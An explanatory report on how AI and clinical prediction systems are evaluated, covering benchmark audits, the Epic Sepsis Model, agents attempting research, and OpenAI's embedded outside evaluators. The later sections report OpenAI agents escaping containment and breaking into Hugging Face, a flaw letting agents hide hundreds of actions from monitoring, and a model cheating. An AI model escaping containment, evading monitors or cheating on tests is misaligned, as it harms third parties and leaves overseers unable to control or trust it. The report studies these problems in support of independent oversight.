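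Anyone relying on a single test's score needs to know about the items in that test. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that rankings of coding models should be published only with audit results, a list of the tests' hidden requirements, and checks for leaks. Where an audit has identified the sound items, Ganhotra also calls for a second score on those items alone.

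The second score would be very useful to a buyer. On SWE-bench Verified, a model that scores 80.9% solves about 404 of the 500 problems. That is 97% of the 418 problems not found faulty if it failed all 82 faulty ones, but only 89% if it passed 31 of the faulty ones, perhaps from memory. OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems that o3 consistently solved, and some of these may have tests so weak that a wrong answer passes. Auditing only the problems that models fail will mostly uncover faults that lower scores, so auditors should also check a random sample of the problems that models pass.

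## Performance outside the test in hospitals and research

A test with a sound answer key and no leaks can still mislead a buyer whose cases differ from those in the test. American hospitals had this problem with the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a condition in which an infection makes organs fail. Sepsis is a leading cause of death in hospitals, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, which had 42% of the US acute care market in 2024 according to TechTarget, released the model in 2018 as part of its patient-record software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

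### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan Medicine

Developers often summarise the performance of a sepsis prediction model with the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic's fact sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

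*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on the records of 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The stays took place between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The researchers excluded alerts that came after a clinician had already intervened, since those came too late to help. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than the developer's figure, according to the paper's summary.

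*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study of two emergency departments in Houston, cites earlier research in which the model, at the standard alert threshold, caught 33% of hospital patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. If those percentages apply to the Michigan stays, about 2,700 would have involved sepsis, and the model would have caught roughly 900 of them. It would have flagged around 7,000 stays in all, nearly a fifth of the total, and more than 6,000 of those alerts would have been false.

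Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical use. Epic's figure may therefore have fairly measured how well the model predicted billing codes.

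The original model also used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Doctors usually order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so the model could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected it. This resembles contamination because part of the answer is in the input, and a developer's test may count the result as a correct prediction even though it gives the doctor no new information.

Differences between hospitals probably mattered too. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes later research that found the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. So the Michigan result does not give the model's accuracy everywhere either. When researchers later ran the original model at four health systems, its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, with the highest value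 slightly above Epic's claim.

### The revised model at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022 that was meant to fix these problems. Each hospital can fine-tune it on its own past patients' records. By August 2025 Epic counted 731 hospitals using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits at four systems that had fine-tuned the new version of Epic's model and put it into use. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic reported, and it outperformed the original at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers found the risk score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

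| Health system | Sepsis rate | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

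A hospital like Michigan's that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would miss many of the patients it meant to identify. The model also performed better where more cases began in the emergency department. The researchers think the model detects infections patients have on arrival more easily than those they develop on a ward, which tend to be more complicated.

The new version gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded from these figures patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The model could not have warned anyone about them, so the 60% of included cases it caught there amounts to at most 42% of all sepsis cases (0.6 × 0.7).

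A hospital also needs to know how the AUC was calculated. The new version scores each patient every 15 minutes, and the main analysis counts a patient as caught if any score before the onset of sepsis crosses the threshold, but nurses have to deal with each alert separately. Wong and colleagues found that, over a 12-hour horizon, staff would need to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis. Another validation of the new version, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, reports an AUC of 0.86 per hospital stay but 0.62 per prediction for the same patients, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

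The 2026 study identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, so this effect was probably small. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

Most hospitals have no such study to consult. TechTarget describes a Northwell Health review that looked for outside validations of any Epic prediction tool up to August 2025. The review included 22 studies covering 34 sites.

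### Changing the mix of cases

The sepsis results vary for several reasons at once, so an invented example is clearer. Suppose a system is right on 95% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones. Its overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind is. On a test where 80% of cases are easy, it scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50, or 86%. At a hospital where only 30% are easy, the same system, marked just as correctly, scores 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 50, or 63.5%.

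If a hospital's mix of cases differs from the test's, a buyer can correct for the difference by reweighting the test results to match its own mix. To do this, it needs the accuracy on each kind of case and a way to tell the kinds apart, both of which certificates often omit. It also has to assume that hard cases at its hospital are about as hard as those in the test.

Reweighting makes the answer less precise, though. In a test of 100 cases, only 20 would be hard, and the system would have got 10 of those right. The 86% score would have a margin of error of about 6 points, while the reweighted 63.5% would have a margin of about 15, because 70% of its weight rests on those 20 cases. A test for wide use should therefore include plenty of cases of each kind, even kinds that are rare where the testers work.

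Suppose a tenth of real cases are of a kind the test never included, and the rest match the test exactly. The system gets 86% of the familiar cases right, which contributes 0.9 × 86, or 77.4, percentage points to overall accuracy. The unfamiliar cases could contribute anything from 0 to 10 points, so overall accuracy is between 77.4% and 87.4%.

Reweighting can't narrow this range, because there are no test results for the unfamiliar cases to give more weight to. Testing more cases of the familiar kinds wouldn't narrow it either, however many were added. The buyer has to test some of the unfamiliar cases or find a good argument that they resemble familiar ones. It may be difficult even to discover that unfamiliar cases exist. The patients without an early blood count were unusually easy to identify, because Epic's developers had warned that the scores were unreliable for them.

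### How much a clean record proves

For some uses, a buyer cares more about rare, serious failures than about average accuracy. Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence. For large n, this rate is about 3/n, since −ln(0.05) is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

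A system that completes 300 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to about 1%, which would mean about 100 failures a day if it handled 10,000 cases daily. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise that upper limit to about 1.6%. To show that failures are rarer than one in 10,000, an examiner would need about 30,000 trials without any.

The trials have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to a single trial, because a system that can answer one version will probably answer them all. The 1% limit also applies only to the kinds of case in the test. If a tenth of real cases are of an untested kind and the system fails all of them, a system that passed all 300 trials could still have an overall failure rate of 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or nearly 11%.

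### Research questions with no answer key

These calculations all assume that someone can mark each case right or wrong. Research has no answer key, so examiners have to rely on expert judgement, as colleges do with portfolios and METR did with its open-ended tasks. AI developers are particularly interested in whether their systems can do AI research, because that might greatly speed up progress.

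In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an AI agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the findings. The paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a conference.

The more common approach is to send AI-written papers to a conference for blind review. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

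The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. The research question in one was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The question in the other was how to detect when the data fed to a model for tables have drifted from the kind it was built to handle, a version of the hospitals' problem. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets.

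Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on the model, access to powerful processors and the open web, and five days to work, which the team later extended to six. It could also send drafts to several AI reviewers. The team worked around a software fault and asked for clearer writing, but gave no advice on either question.

The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the paper on drifting data got a 1. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute called the persona paper's experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand" and thought the agent had hand-picked the main traits it studied. The other paper's agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called "a huge leap".

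The agents were much better at engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and checked the results. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers also found the agents' opening ideas sensible and similar to their own early ideas.

The agents ran into trouble when those ideas didn't work. The persona agent had planned to spend up to 48 hours comparing three methods, but settled on the first after five hours because it gave some basic positive results. The other agent tried and dropped six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that the task was impossible. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

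The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human ones, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. If AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could train models on their verdicts. This study doesn't show whether they can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

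### What two rejections can show

Two failures are very weak evidence about a success rate. An agent that succeeded on 77% of such questions would still fail two in a row about 5% of the time, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. Before the experiment, the colleagues gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that estimate was right, two rejections would happen about half the time (0.7²), so the verdicts alone are no reason to doubt it.

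The records of how the agents worked are better evidence. The same failures appeared in two earlier pilot runs and in a repeat of the data question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. That agent used up its whole budget in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused, and again ran experiments too small to support a conclusion. OpenClaw is unlikely to have caused these failures, since they recurred with a different model and harness.

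Interpreting such records takes judgement, however, and Kirgis and colleagues are open about their leanings. Some of the core team have argued publicly that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely soon. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own approach to the question, and are also co-authors of the study. These factors seem unlikely to have lowered good papers' scores to 1 and 2, but they could affect the score of a paper near the borderline.

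The study also lacks a human comparison. The original authors had months, and a capable researcher with six days might have produced a weak paper too. The agents had to hand in a paper whatever happened, whereas a person could have reported that the question needed more time. Giving the same brief to a few outside researchers, and having the authors review all the papers without knowing who wrote them, would help with both problems.

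The result also covers only the models the team could test at the time. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do AI research, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. The best-supported claim is that, in mid-2026, agents that could handle the engineering of a research project still chose badly between research directions on two real questions.

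### Predicting success from the demands of a task

Nobody can test a system on every kind of case, so it would help to predict how it will do on new ones. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, propose a method called ADeLe for language models. ADeLe rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, attention or social science, on a scale from 0 (none) to 5 or more.

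Written guides define every level with examples. GPT-4o applied the guides to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, and its ratings of a sample agreed well with those of five people. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the questions and calculated each model's ability on each scale. A model has an ability of 4 in logical reasoning if it gets half of the level-4 questions right. The calculation uses only questions whose other demands are no higher than 4, so that other difficulties don't interfere.

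Comparing a model's ability profile with a test's demand profile can explain results that look contradictory. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although both supposedly test mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical GSM8K question demands only 2, 1 and 0, while the Olympiad questions demand around 4 and sometimes 5. If the model's quantitative ability fell to 3, its GSM8K score would hardly change, but its Olympiad score would drop further.

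The ratings also show what a benchmark leaves out. A test of logical reasoning, for example, should include questions that require many different levels of logical reasoning and make few other demands. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning varied more in how much applied and social science it required than in how much logical reasoning it required.

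Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each language model. The statistical model estimates the probability that the language model will answer a question correctly, based on the question's demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. The researchers tested it on questions it had not seen, including questions from tasks and whole benchmarks left out of its training. The AUC here is the chance that the statistical model gives a higher probability to a question the language model gets right than to one it gets wrong.

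| Questions to predict | AUC | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the questions' text also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. Predictions based on what questions demand therefore seem to generalize better than predictions based on how they are worded.

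*ADeLe*, a blog post from Microsoft, which took part in the work, says that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the paper, give an AUC of 0.85 for GPT-4o on new tasks. AUC is also a different measure from accuracy. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be 71% accurate but have an AUC of only 0.5.

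Even so, such a prediction could help with the untested tenth of cases in the earlier example. If ADeLe predicted 60% success on them, the best estimate of overall accuracy would be 77.4 + 6, or 83.4%, instead of a range from 77.4% to 87.4%. This estimate depends on the assumption that the 18 scales capture whatever makes the new cases hard. A hospital's cases might be hard because records are missing or a local abbreviation is unfamiliar, and it isn't obvious that any of the scales measures these difficulties.

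The method worked least well on the models buyers now most need to assess, those that reason at length before they answer. According to the preprint, moving to new benchmarks lowered the AUC by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models, but by only 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The strongest of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, which later models have since overtaken. Zhou and colleagues attribute the larger drop to a shortage of very hard questions, since a model that seldom fails leaves few failures to train the method on. Harder questions and higher levels on the scales might fix this, and Zhou and colleagues say the scales will need to be extended.

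ADeLe also covers only written questions that software or another model can mark. A six-day research project involves hundreds of choices, and its difficulty depends partly on what the agent decides to try. Someone could rate the demands of the question about drifting data, but both agents that attempted it understood it well enough and went wrong when deciding what to do after the first ideas failed.

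## Outside evaluators inside OpenAI

An outside examiner can test a finished model, but usually cannot see what data the developer trained it on or how the model behaves in the developer's daily work. ARC Prize, for example, could not check whether models had been trained on thousands of similar games. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to some of its internal models, records or staff, and could look for evidence of such training directly. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations to do this kind of work.

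Third-party evaluators include non-profits, such as METR and Transluce, and companies, such as Artificial Analysis. Several governments have their own institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Other evaluators are known mainly for a test they created, as Epoch AI is for FrontierMath. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how MLCommons runs its AILuminate safety test privately and keeps spare sets of prompts so it can rotate them.

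Even a government institute may not get to test the final version of a model's safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the safeguards worked, so the public had to rely on the company's word.

### The September pledges and the dismissals

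In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, examine its records of the attack. Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that three researchers spent six days on site over three visits. The researchers had so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

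CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a closer arrangement that the two non-profits also tried that summer. Between 21 July and 11 August, each sent one researcher to study the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers found several flaws, including a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

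On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, which he said would be "employee-like". Ten days later OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles included time for the company to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

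Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that developers are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

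Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports OpenAI's reply of 9 October. The company said its investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had described in an open letter. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

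thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI parted with the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Both accounts therefore connect the dismissals with contacts outside the company, but they disagree about whether anyone passed on confidential information and whether that was the real motive. OpenAI has not published details of the alleged breach, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

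An engineer who has seen METR's main contact lose his job over how he talked to METR will probably say less to the next embedded evaluator, even if OpenAI had good grounds for firing him.

### The four agreements of November

OpenAI announced the agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September.

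Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the fullest account by an evaluator. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the questions for its team of six, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details of that team's access. For METR and Goodfire, most of the terms below come from OpenAI's announcement as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

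| | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce bad behaviour that its own checks missed? | Do models try to subvert human control, and would OpenAI notice? | How good are OpenAI's own tests of whether trained models behave as intended? | What do a model's internal workings reveal during training? |
| Models and records | Saved versions of the model from that run, with training, test and monitoring records | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results and flagged behaviour | A handful of models, their raw written reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
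| Staff | None listed | Employees OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Duration | Unclear | Four months | Six weeks from early December, with a longer follow-up planned for early 2027 | Unclear |
| Publication | Yes, after redaction | Two reports, after redaction | One report, after redaction, with no results on internal-only models | Findings as the work progresses, after redaction |
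| Payment from OpenAI | None | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unclear |

The entry for METR's payment is based on METR's general policy. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and tokens.

METR can choose what to look for within the training run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Finding no problems in one run would be little evidence about the others. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

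Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert control, that strong tests do not elicit this behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

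Apollo also can't publish something it hears in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, Apollo might check the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to confirm the remark, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps gossip out of the report, but it may also keep out a true remark if the relevant records lie outside the agreed scope.

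Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. If OpenAI's tests work well on released models and badly on the newest internal one, the public report will include only the favorable results. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce also plans to publish a record of the access it requested and was refused, which will help readers judge how much it could have missed.

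Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve the models. thezvi compares this to contract work. If Goodfire works under OpenAI's direction, its work would count as first-party assessment in the ISO/IEC vocabulary.

By early December Apollo was reportedly unhappy with its access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as "one part of one model's training." If so, Apollo would struggle to assess the claim about internal use. The report is short and from a minor outlet, so Apollo's own account of the limits will be better evidence.

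### What an employee can see

Critics complained at once that the November terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio: *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Transluce, which accepted the terms, also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

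The restriction on which staff can be interviewed could matter a great deal. Suppose three of the 60 engineers on a project know about a serious fault, and OpenAI approves ten of the 60 for interviews. Even if it picked the ten at random, there would be only about a 43% chance that at least one of them knew about the fault. Managers might also approve senior people who speak well about the project but have little to do with its daily problems. OpenAI gave protection against blind spots as a reason for outside assessment in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), but interviewees approved by management are likely to share some of management's blind spots.

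OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. OpenAI also has a reason for caution, because CNA reports that AI companies worry evaluators could take secrets to rivals. That worry would be more serious if an evaluator worked for several developers in turn.

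There is some evidence that disclosure terms are improving. In the summer, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, whereas Apollo and Transluce can say publicly if redactions affected their conclusions. But the promise of employee-like access was about what evaluators could see. METR had said in October that, for independent experiments, this would ideally involve access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI could have used that description as a starting point without waiting for an industry standard.

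It is less clear how Anthropic has carried out its own pledge. Boise State Public Radio mentioned in November that the company had said it would set up an embedded programme, but described no agreements. METR lists its 22 September assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as a partnership, but it uses the same label for assessments going back to 2023. The label therefore shows that the two cooperated, but not that any METR staff worked inside Anthropic.

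### How dependence biases an honest report

Even an honest evaluator can mislead the public if outside pressure biases its judgement. The simplest such pressure is financial, because an organisation that relies on one client to pay its salaries has a reason to interpret ambiguous evidence in that client's favour. METR and Transluce avoid this by taking no money from OpenAI for these assessments, but they still depend on OpenAI for permission to study its unreleased models.

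Developers' control over renewed access can distort the results even if no evaluator alters a report. Suppose ten honest evaluators examine equally risky models. Five are strict and report a serious problem 60% of the time, and five are lenient and do so 20% of the time, for an average of 40%. If developers invite back only those who found nothing serious, about two strict evaluators and four lenient ones remain after the first round, and the average falls to 33%. After a second round it falls to 28%, so the models look safer even though their risk hasn't changed.

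METR disclosed in a note that OpenAI's staff had to approve its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. The published report still drew attention to the model's cheating, so the review did not remove everything unwelcome. Readers cannot tell whether it removed anything else, or whether METR left out a criticism because it expected OpenAI to object. Similarly, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed several companies, states that the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

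A ban on removing findings just because they are unfavourable solves only part of the problem. The most damaging evidence often describes a company's systems in the most detail, so it contains the most intellectual property. A lawyer who applied the redaction rule fairly might still remove more of the evidence for the worst findings than for mild ones.

People also move between evaluators and developers. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Evaluators who might sell their company to a developer, or apply for a job there, have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Former employees can be better examiners, though, because they know where to look. OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols, and a cool-off period is a sensible compromise if it is long enough.

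### The evaluators' conditions and their own independence

On 18 September, two months before the agreements, an association of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that:

- Evaluators should be independent of the companies. This rules out ownership by an AI developer, other significant business with it, and any payment that depends on the findings.
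- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms. They should be able to speak freely to the board and publish their findings after a time-limited redaction process.
- Companies should not be able to retaliate, and evaluators need funding that will continue after a harsh report.
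- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, apart from customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

The November agreements clearly meet only the second condition, at least in the number of organisations. They partly meet the third, since Transluce can take its concerns directly to the board's safety committee and report OpenAI's refusals, but cannot publish results on internal-only models. They fail the fifth. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity, and his organisation accepted much less than the letter asks for. That may have been reasonable if the alternative was no access, but it also shows how little bargaining power evaluators have when the developer can refuse.

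In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the Forum's twelve member organisations meet even their own first condition. He argues that the same wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund the charities that set up the evaluators, and that staff move between all three. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight. Hedley previously worked as a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, then at a research centre and a grant-making charity within the same network of funders.

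He applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. He suggests that people would distrust such an arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators called themselves "Cleaner Futures".

Bak-Coleman is right that non-profit status is not enough to make an evaluator independent. But his evidence is about connections, and he doesn't identify an assessment that they distorted. Such connections could bias an evaluator in either direction. A donor with shares in an AI company might prefer reassuring reports, while one who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe might prefer alarming ones. METR's findings about GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's monitoring were unflattering, which is some evidence against a bias towards reassurance but none against a bias towards alarm. A better check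 would be to give the same records to an evaluator with quite different funders and see whether it reached the same conclusions.

Pooled funding would make evaluators less dependent on any one company. Every large developer would pay into a common fund, and a board that the developers don't control would distribute the money. An evaluator that now gets 40% of its income from one developer could lose all of that income over a harsh report. If five developers had to pay equally into a fund, it would lose nothing. If the payments were voluntary and the offended company left, the fund would shrink by a fifth, and other evaluators would lose money too. They might then press the evaluator that wrote the report to be more diplomatic.

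A pool's board would also have to come from outside the circle that Bak-Coleman describes. The pool would do little for METR and Transluce in the present case, because they depend on OpenAI for access, not payment. A guarantee of continued access after an unfavourable report would help them more than a grant.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 framework with 47 co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to help readers tell a brief outside assessment of a company from a thorough investigation. MINT Research describes the framework as the founding document of AVERI, a research institute led by Miles Brundage, who used to run OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams.

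Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, with restricted access, much like the better outside testing that developers already allow. At Levels 2 and 3, auditors see progressively more of the company's non-public information and rely less on its unverified statements. Level 4 is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, and would be strong enough for governments to rely on in a treaty.

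Apollo's claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use illustrates the difference. An auditor with Level 1 access might read the incidents that OpenAI's monitors had flagged and conclude that none was an attempt at subversion, but could not tell from those incidents whether the monitors had missed any attempts.

With deeper access, the auditor could draw its own random sample from the records of all internal use. If 3,000 independent sessions contained no attempt, the auditor could conclude from the rule of three, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was below about one in 1,000. This assumes that the auditor would recognise an attempt and that OpenAI had supplied complete records. At Level 4 the auditor would also have to verify that the records were complete, for example by collecting them directly from the company's computers as the models ran.

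The November agreements seem closest to Level 1, although access to raw reasoning and unfinished models goes beyond most earlier outside testing. The agreements are temporary, and OpenAI decides which records and people the evaluators can reach. If Apollo finds an attempt at subversion under these terms, that will be strong evidence of a problem, but a finding of none will cover only the models, records and months that OpenAI agreed to include.

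## Laws and standards for those who certify

OpenAI could choose which models and employees its embedded evaluators would see because no law required it to admit them. California has started to regulate evaluators, though it does not yet require any developer to hire one. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state approve organisations that assess the risks of AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a public register of AI auditors. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that SB 813 passed the Senate by 31 votes to 7 in January and the Assembly by 67 to 6 in August. The Senate then accepted the Assembly's amendments with no votes against.

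### Who may examine AI systems in California

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency can designate an AI auditor as an independent verification organisation, or IVO. Individuals, companies, universities and non-profits are eligible if they have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the detailed criteria, with advice from working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

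AB 1405 works more like a business register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor supplies contact details, a list of any certifications it holds, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. Registered auditors must assign competent staff, but the law does not provide for testing competence before registration, so a registration number in an advertisement means that the auditor filled in the form, paid the fee and is still on the register.

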